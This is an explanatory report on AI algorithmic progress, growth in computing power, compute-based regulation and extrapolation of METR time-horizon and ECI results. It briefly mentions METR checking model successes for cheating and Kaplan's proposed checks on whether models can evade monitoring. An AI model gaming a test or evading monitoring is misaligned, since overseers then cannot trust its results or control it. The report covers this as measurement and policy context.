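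At 10¹⁹ FLOP, moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 text came from web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, the people compiling training text were training software to pick out the text most likely to improve a model.

Changing both together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. If the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold were independent, they would multiply to 44-fold, so here too they overlap.

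A training run of 10¹⁹ FLOP is very small by current standards, and the balance could be different in a large one. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has room for only some of what it could learn, while a large one has room for almost everything. They also think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made huge training runs possible, by keeping them stable and within the limits of computer memory. An experiment that compares small models would miss most of that benefit.

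Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, had already argued that most of the gains came from data. He saw signs that algorithms were starting to contribute more, especially in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and training reinforces the behaviour that succeeds. But he thought this was partly a data breakthrough too, since a model must sometimes succeed at a task before it can learn from its successes.

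Progress from data may be harder to sustain, because the supply of web text to filter is limited. Patel and Han did not test whether text written by AI can make up for that limit. They report a suggestion by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could speed up work on data a lot, since testing a data set is a simple experiment.

### Similar numbers for different things

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) put the results of many benchmarks on one scale and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability was falling about sixfold a year. This figure is higher than the one from loss, which is not surprising because benchmark scores reflect a model's whole training, including reinforcement learning.

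Gundlach also led *Price of Progress*, a 2025 study which found that the cost of getting answers of a given quality fell about threefold a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware. The study used only the prices of open models, which any company can download and offer to customers, to keep changes in profit margins out of the result. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year.

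| Estimate | What becomes cheaper | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | Training a model to a given loss | 2.7 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | The same, adding up known innovations | 2.1 times |
| Patel and Han, 2019 to 2025 | Training a small model to a given score on easy tests | 1.6 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training a model to a given score across many benchmarks | 6 times |
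| *Price of Progress* | Running a model of a given quality | 3 times |
| Amodei's guess in 2025 | Training, by any new method | 4 times |

The physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks the figures of three to four agree by coincidence. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, he says he is no expert on the subject but argues that the figures describe quite different kinds of progress. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer itself and the correction to Kaplan's rule, add up to less than a factor of ten, or about 30% a year.

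He explains the rest case by case. Following Gundlach and colleagues, he attributes most of the trend in loss to scale dependence. He thinks falling prices come mostly from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. Small models then improve whenever the large ones do, without any improvement in the learning algorithm.

He suspects that Amodei's figure counts some gains twice. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of their theoretical speed. It buys more chips, and the rate drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Better programming then brings the rate back to 60%. Someone might record that recovery as a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but multiplying it by the growth in the number of chips would count the same computing power twice.

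One of many replies to Byrnes, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, written mostly by Claude with a human's revisions, argued that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only six innovations, while the field had produced more than 40. Its list included Muon, a newer training method that alone saves about a factor of two. Byrnes had originally estimated the gain from improvements to the core algorithm at a factor of three to five, but he raised this to ten after such objections. Gundlach replied that his group had set out to explain progress up to 2023 and that some of the listed innovations came later.

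The same critic pointed to Gopher, a 2021 model from the AI company DeepMind, which matched two families of 2023 models on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes answered that DeepMind had trained Gopher on about twenty times as much text from books. The example therefore doesn't show whether data or methods made the difference.

Another commenter doubted that scale dependence had misled Ho and colleagues, since they had models of different sizes from the same years and could in principle separate the effect of size from that of date. This is difficult in practice because later models also tended to be larger. Ho accepts much of the criticism. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he writes that most of the measured progress might come from better data, and that much of it might come from scaling up a handful of scale-dependent changes. He adds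 that relaxing some of the assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, and costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, halving every nine months, which is in line with the usual figure. Byrnes suggests that this fall could combine 6-fold cheaper hardware, 5-fold better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold better use of the chips and 8-fold better data. He chose these factors to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

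Training contests offer a cleaner test because they fix the model's size and the target. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which began in May 2024, entrants compete to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a set loss in the least time. According to an analysis in the replies to Byrnes, records after about the twelfth brought smaller improvements. Some of the gains also have little to do with learning. One entrant saved 9% of the time by installing a newer version of a software library. Easy improvements will probably run out sooner in a contest with a fixed model size and target than at the frontier, where both keep changing.

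The total gain in training efficiency matters more for estimating when human-level AI will arrive than how its parts are labelled. But the parts affect how long the total can keep growing, because a chip can't run at more than 100% of its speed and a one-off change of architecture can't be repeated.

### What the companies have disclosed

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that outsiders had previously had to guess. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of loss in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the latest models are below 0.8.

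The improvement was very uneven. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that GPT-5.2 was not much better than GPT-4 by this measure, although it came almost three years later. Loss then began to fall again, and steeply. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation.

OpenAI's models improved a great deal while their loss barely changed. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, compared loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The Chinese news site IT之家 reports his figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* (2026). GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. With a loss of 0.902, o3 scored 149. Both o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which work through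 a problem at length before they answer. Developers train them to do this mainly by reinforcement learning.

Measuring efficiency by loss, as Ho and colleagues did in 2024, would have shown almost no progress between GPT-4o and o3. Gundlach and colleagues cite a separate estimate, by Ho and a co-author, that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Reasoning models also cost much more to run.

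Kaplan's essay, published on December 4, 2026, also gives a rare indication of how much compute Anthropic uses. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. He writes that outside estimates have usually been too high and that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same points that day and added, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, that some of the models used far less. He believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, although he can't see their figures. If he is right, the pattern may be weaker at other companies.

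This matters for any estimate that relied on guessed training compute. Researchers who work from benchmark scores in effect observe how much models have improved, remove the part they attribute to compute, and call the remainder efficiency. Suppose a year's progress was worth a 12-fold increase in effective compute. If they think training compute grew 4-fold, they conclude that efficiency grew 3-fold. But if compute grew only 2-fold, efficiency grew 6-fold.

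Overestimating compute leads outsiders to underestimate efficiency gains only if the error grows over time. If they had always overestimated compute by the same factor, they would still have estimated its growth rate correctly, and therefore the efficiency gains too. But if their overestimates have grown as companies became more secretive, they have underestimated recent efficiency gains, and even an estimate of sixfold a year could be too low for Anthropic.

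Correcting the split doesn't change the expected date as long as both trends continue, because 2 × 6 and 4 × 3 both equal 12. It does change the date if training compute stops growing. A gap of four orders of magnitude would then take 8.4 years to close if efficiency grows 3-fold a year, or 5.1 years if it grows 6-fold.

Kaplan's figures also make it harder to explain recent progress by scale dependence. An old innovation can yield more each year only if training runs keep getting much bigger, and some of the models that advanced the frontier were apparently trained without an enormous run. Gundlach and colleagues covered innovations only up to 2023, and most of the advances in reinforcement learning came later, so their result may describe the decade of the transformer better than it describes 2026.

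Compute is still important. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a company's need for computing power can keep growing even if its final training runs stay fairly small. Limiting the size of those runs would not stop the research.

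## Computing power available to leading and smaller developers

AI companies use their chips to train models, run experiments that lead to better methods, and serve customers. A company's total computing power therefore affects how quickly its methods improve as well as how large its training runs can be.

### How fast computing power is growing

Analysts count AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that could do the same amount of computation. In January 2026 Epoch AI released a database that put the world total above 15 million. Chip makers often keep their exact sales secret, so Epoch AI worked from financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reports that global capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since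 2022, doubling about every seven months (90% confidence interval of six to eight months).

By November 2026, a newer estimate from Epoch AI showed slower growth. The capacity added each quarter had increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The older figure includes 2023, when additions grew roughly sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Some signs point to a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull while Nvidia moves to its next generation of chips. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the world total will eventually grow at that rate too.

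The leading companies' computing power has been growing faster than the world's total. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts these figures into chips, using Nvidia's specifications and a guess at which chips OpenAI had. This gives about 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 and 1.7 million in 2025, or roughly fourfold growth a year. Dividing OpenAI's reported cloud bill by plausible rental prices gives a similar number.

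| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5 times | 5 months |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2023 to 2025 | 4 times | 6 months |
| World AI computing capacity, since 2022 | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| World capacity added each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
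| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | 1.7 times | 16 months |

The top row is the least certain for recent years because companies have disclosed little since early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows by a factor of four to six a year, and that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But Kaplan's figures for Claude suggest that outsiders' estimates have been too high.

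OpenAI and Anthropic could expand their computing power faster than the industry because they started with a small share of the world's working AI chips, probably 15% to 20% at the end of 2025. If two companies had 20% between them and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, their computing power could grow only about as fast as the world total.

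### Limits on further growth

Larger computing projects take longer. A developer can rent a thousand chips within days, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one or two years, and building an advanced chip factory takes four or five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the time needed. Investors also like to see what one project earns before they pay for another ten times as large. If OpenAI's stock of chips kept growing at its 2025 rate, it would be worth a trillion dollars by around 2030. Allowing for longer delays, Epoch AI expected it to reach that value in about 2035.

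OpenAI's spending has not slowed yet. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, whereas Epoch AI's calculation assumed growth of 2.2-fold a year. Builders have also beaten the usual schedules, with xAI finishing its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

Electricity is one reason for the delays. AI draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Computation per watt has therefore grown about 1.4-fold a year, which reduces the shortage but does not end it. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build, and OpenAI expects to need more than ten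 gigawatts in 2027.

Chips and memory are scarce too. Chip factories can install more machines in about two years, but eventually the industry will need new factories. Alderson reports in *Is the AI compute crunch here?* that the price of one common type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. He thinks shortages of power, memory, chips or workers cause data centre delays that people often blame on nervous investors.

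Lenders have so far been willing to finance large purchases of computing power. In November 2025 Anthropic, with annual revenue of less than $9 billion, announced a $50 billion building programme. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind it, of which $34.5 billion is for chips and about $15 billion for data centres. The chip designer Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that promise, at 8.5% interest compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI computing power.

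Funding could become a constraint later. Epoch AI expected the capital spending of five large technology companies to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth depends increasingly on borrowing. The Information cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, and a projection that demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030. It puts the total investment needed at close to $7 trillion, or about $45 billion a gigawatt.

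Developers also need more text to train on. They have been training models on more data relative to their size, partly because smaller models are cheaper to run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of training data to active parameters (those the model uses for each token) has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens. If compute grows fourfold a year and the ratio keeps rising at that rate, tokens must grow 3.5-fold a year and parameters only 1.1-fold. Developers would then need ten times as much text every 22 months, and the supply of human-written text grows far more slowly. AI-generated text and reinforcement learning can fill some of the gap, but nobody has shown how much.

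Finally, a developer could train for longer. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and perhaps 30% of that in a training run, so 100,000 of them need about 39 days to do 10²⁶ FLOP. A run ten times as large would take more than a year, and by then the methods would be a year out of date. It makes more sense to use more chips, but those chips then can't run experiments or serve customers. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that early in 2025, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. By the end of that year, OpenAI had so many more chips that the same run would have taken about 15% of them.

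Anthropic probably had at least a million H100-equivalents by then, so it could have trained models far larger than 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of its 2026 models were smaller, which looks more like a choice about how to use its chips than a shortage of them.

### How much a compute slowdown would delay AI

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated how slower growth in compute would affect METR's time horizon. Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C and algorithmic efficiency A:

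Y = F(A × C)

The second describes how efficiency improves:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The constant λ measures how much running more experiments helps, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find as efficiency rises. If experimental compute grows steadily, efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times that rate, with both rates measured logarithmically. One estimate of λ/β for OpenAI is about 0.95. If OpenAI's experimental compute grew fourfold a year, its efficiency would eventually grow about 3.7-fold a year.

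Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In the model, this can happen only if F is a power law, which makes the time horizon's growth rate proportional to that of compute. The time horizon had been doubling every seven months. If compute growth halved on a logarithmic scale, for example from fourfold to twofold a year, the time horizon would double every 14 months.

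Whitfill and colleagues checked the power law on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because each family includes several sizes trained with the same methods. Ten times as much training compute went with a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The relationship held reasonably well over four orders of magnitude, though it flattened slightly among the largest models. They inferred most of these time horizons from other benchmarks, and they don't consider the test decisive.

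In OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, compute grows at about its usual rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, completed half the time | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, completed half the time | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, completed 80% of the time | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, half the time, if extra compute helps less and less | 7 years |

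Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins. The last row allows for the flattening among the largest models, which raises the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven. The delay therefore depends heavily on how a few large models performed.

The model's most questionable assumption is that only compute limits research. It leaves out researchers, human or AI, and so rules out a feedback loop in which AI improves itself without more chips. Including human researchers in the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth would then slow the time horizon's growth by 45% instead of 50%. AI researchers could matter much more, because a company can add them far faster than it can hire people. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR attributed most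 of a recent speed-up there to AI, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If METR is right, the delays in the table are probably too long.

The spending projections were also made before the 2026 boom. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. Lenders have noticed this growth, so the slowdown may begin later than 2028.

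### When spending can no longer grow

Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, this spending would have to more than double every year to keep their computing power growing fourfold annually. It would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $8 trillion in 2030, which Epoch AI thinks is possible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

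But computing power would keep growing for years even if spending stayed flat. Suppose the world's stock of chips has just tripled in a year, so that two-thirds of it is new. If companies then spend the same amount every year and chip performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, the stock's total computing power grows 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third, ignoring worn-out chips. If efficiency also keeps tripling every year, effective compute still grows 4.5-fold in the third year.

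Some evidence supports people who expect efficiency gains to keep progress going. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic argues that progress may even accelerate without much larger training runs as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, IT之家 reports. But in Whitfill and colleagues' model, efficiency gains slow when compute growth slows, and Gundlach and colleagues' work on scale-dependent innovations suggests a similar link. No leading developer has yet had to work for years with a nearly fixed supply of chips, so nobody has observed which effect is stronger.

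### What smaller developers can train

Efficiency gains also bring old capabilities within reach of people with much less computing power. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The requirement falls sixfold a year, the rate measured by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The time it takes to fall to 10²⁴ FLOP is

log₁₀(100) / log₁₀(6) = 2 / 0.78 = 2.6 years

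If the computing requirement fell only threefold a year, a job that takes 100,000 H100s 39 days could be done by 1,000 of them in the same period after 4.2 years. Renting those 1,000 chips would cost just under $3 million, assuming $3 per chip-hour. Cloud companies already rent out roughly that many at short notice, so the job would no longer be confined to companies that can build giant data centres.

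Many innovations help less in small training runs (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*), so a small developer may not get their full benefit. Methods that helped the leaders most would then lower the compute requirement more slowly for everybody else.

Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect is that everyone can reach a higher level with the computing power they have. A developer with 100 times as much compute as its rival keeps that advantage if both become six times as efficient. Large investors therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and other developers get them later. Pilz and colleagues want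 the leaders to test for dangerous capabilities and share what they find, and governments to prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

The faster smaller developers progress, the less warning time governments have, even if the leader remains just as far ahead in compute. A developer with 100 times less compute than the leader is 2.6 years behind if its compute stays fixed and its efficiency grows sixfold a year, but only 1.4 years behind if its compute also quadruples every year.

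Leading developers will not necessarily spend less when training becomes cheaper. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* explains that the effect on spending depends on whether AI can replace other things people pay for. If it can, people shift spending from those things to AI as its price falls.

### How far behind the followers are

The best evidence on developers behind the leaders comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days these models took to match earlier scores by closed models. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. According to Epoch AI, the average lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index since January 2026 was four months, or 8 points,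 which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months on METR's long software tasks.

The lag is longer for hacking. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated that the model's predecessor, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier models. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

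A model half a year behind the leading ones can still do harm. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 per attack.

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card lagged the frontier by a year or less. *Small models, big threats* (2026) argues that some harmful campaigns need only modest computing power, so models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could carry them out. But if a danger requires millions of copies of a capable model working together, having the model's parameters is not enough, because somebody still has to pay for the chips to run the copies.

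Benchmark lags can also understate the gap. Developers can train towards public tests, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. The comparisons also leave out any stronger models that the leading companies have not released.

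Smaller developers also depend on the leaders. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a developer four months behind the leader has only 2.3 times less of it. Yet Epoch AI estimates that a major Huawei data centre in China has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, xAI's Colossus 2. Chinese companies must be making up much of the difference in some other way. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its companies could not follow American ones. Chinese companies train on the output of American models, adopt methods already shown to work, and buy similar training exercises more cheaply. If that estimate is right, a slowdown by the American leaders would also slow Chinese companies, so today's lag is a poor guide to how soon China would overtake the United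 States.

### Rules based on a compute threshold

Several governments have used training compute to decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for models it presumes to carry systemic risk, and an American export framework used 10²⁶. Such rules are convenient because developers can estimate compute before training starts, but a fixed threshold covers more models as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed the European threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with many models or keep raising the threshold.

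Raising the compute threshold would help regulators concentrate on the frontier, but it would also exempt dangerous models. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now will take 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. The threshold would have to fall sixfold every year to keep covering that capability, but rise about fivefold every year to cover only the largest training runs.

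McCandlish says that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP already misses some capable models, and that relying on it left an incident involving Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, outside the rules. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, though it expects this to cover more of its own models. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, that tenfold reduction offsets only about 15 months of progress.

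*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter to select models for regulators to test, and updating the threshold as technology changes. Pretraining loss is an imperfect substitute for compute. In figures Kaplan published, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on Anthropic's capability index, so a limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including tests of finished models, checks on whether they can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the companies.

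## Extrapolating test results

A forecaster can avoid estimating a compute requirement by plotting successive models' scores on a test and extending the line. The forecast then doesn't depend on how much of the improvement came from chips, data or better methods, as long as the overall pace continues. But models soon get nearly full marks on any one test. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out, nobody has written a test both easy enough to register GPT-2, which could barely produce a coherent paragraph, and hard enough to challenge the models of 2025. METR's time horizon and the ECI address this by putting easy and hard tests on one scale.

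### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take people from a second to more than a working day. To time the tasks, it hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR counts only successful attempts and takes the geometric mean of their times, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would.

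The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a typical task gets about four human attempts. METR has no valid human completion time for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it relies on an expert's estimate for those.

METR then runs each model six times on every task. A program scores the results, and staff check suspicious successes for cheating. For each model METR fits this curve:

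log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. The constant α reflects the model's ability, and β measures how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when p is 50%, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β).

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. If each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, it takes two doublings to go from an 80% chance (odds of 4 to 1) to a 50% chance (even odds). A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then have an 80% horizon of 4 hours.

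### From one hour to sixteen

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which found that how long a task takes people strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of just under an hour, and the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A straight line on a logarithmic scale fitted the data with an R² of 0.98 (1 is a perfect fit).

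*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposes an alternative to this exponential interpretation. METR considered an S-shaped curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off, but rejected it because growth shows no sign of slowing. METR adds that small changes in the early data can greatly change the predicted ceiling. This sensitivity is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but it also means the data can't rule out a ceiling.

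In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 and increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The trend since 2019 stayed the same, but the recent trend became steeper.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
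| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold a year, and one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold. Part of the difference between the two columns comes from METR's choice of tasks. The new set lowered the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. But the old tasks also show faster growth after 2024, so the choice of tasks can't explain the whole difference.

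METR first estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 14.5 hours. In March it corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, and by April the estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, as Lee reports. The interval is wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving little evidence of where its ability ended. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer time horizons. People had timed only five of the 31 longest tasks.

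Even so, progress was clearly ahead of the old trend. A METR researcher calculates in *i underestimated ai capabilities again* that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview came close to or passed that more than half a year early.

### How solid the trend is

The doubling time is more reliable than the individual horizons. If METR overestimated the time humans need for every task by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would stay the same.

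In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which would move a forecast by about five months if the horizon doubles every four months, or eight months if it doubles every seven. The doubling time itself could change if METR gave the harder tasks to better testers, because it would then have underestimated how long those tasks take an average professional. ErnestScribbler had no data to check this.

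Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem. METR fits its curve on the assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They relaxed that assumption and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A jump in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold, and forecasters shouldn't read much into how fast models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range. Outside that range the assumption held up fairly well, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

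Other tests give similar growth rates but very different horizons. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's method to unusual machine-learning problems, with human times estimated by a language model, and gets a doubling time of 4.8 months. It puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 38 hours, about three times METR's figure. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, including self-driving and computer use. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

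### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI builds the ECI with item response theory, a statistical method for comparing people who sat different exams. In its basic form, the chance that model i answers question j correctly is

p = σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, its chance is 50%. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known results. For the ECI, whole benchmarks take the place of single questions, and models that took several benchmarks link them together.

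Epoch AI's scores are in arbitrary units, fixed by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. In September 2026, Epoch reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 in November, according to *The Epoch Brief* of November 11. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169, so the five-point gain equals about four months of progress at that rate.

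Forecasters can convert ECI points into time horizons using a rule of thumb, reported by Naam, that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double every 4.3 months, which is almost exactly METR's rate since 2023. This match is weak confirmation, because the rule comes from models that METR had tested. The rule is mainly useful for models too capable for METR's tasks. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that works on AI safety, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the best available models in late 2026 could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

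### Has progress accelerated?

A line can seem to bend upwards just because its last few points are noisy. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for this on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index made from WeirdML, the set of machine-learning problems mentioned above.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest-growing was a straight line and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. Complicated curves nearly always fit past data better, so they fitted each curve to only the earlier results and checked how well it predicted the next six months. Then they added one more result and repeated the test.

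Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best predictor for these three was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not trained models for those conditions. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test for acceleration might have missed a change.

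The three accelerating measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to use because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that other work may not have sped up as much. Several other accelerating curves also predicted nearly as well as the pair of lines. A single switch to a faster steady rate and a curve that keeps getting steeper look much the same over two years but lead to very different dates. METR found a speed-up inside Anthropic, which was 1.9-fold on the company's internal index according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This fits a further acceleration better than a steady rate.

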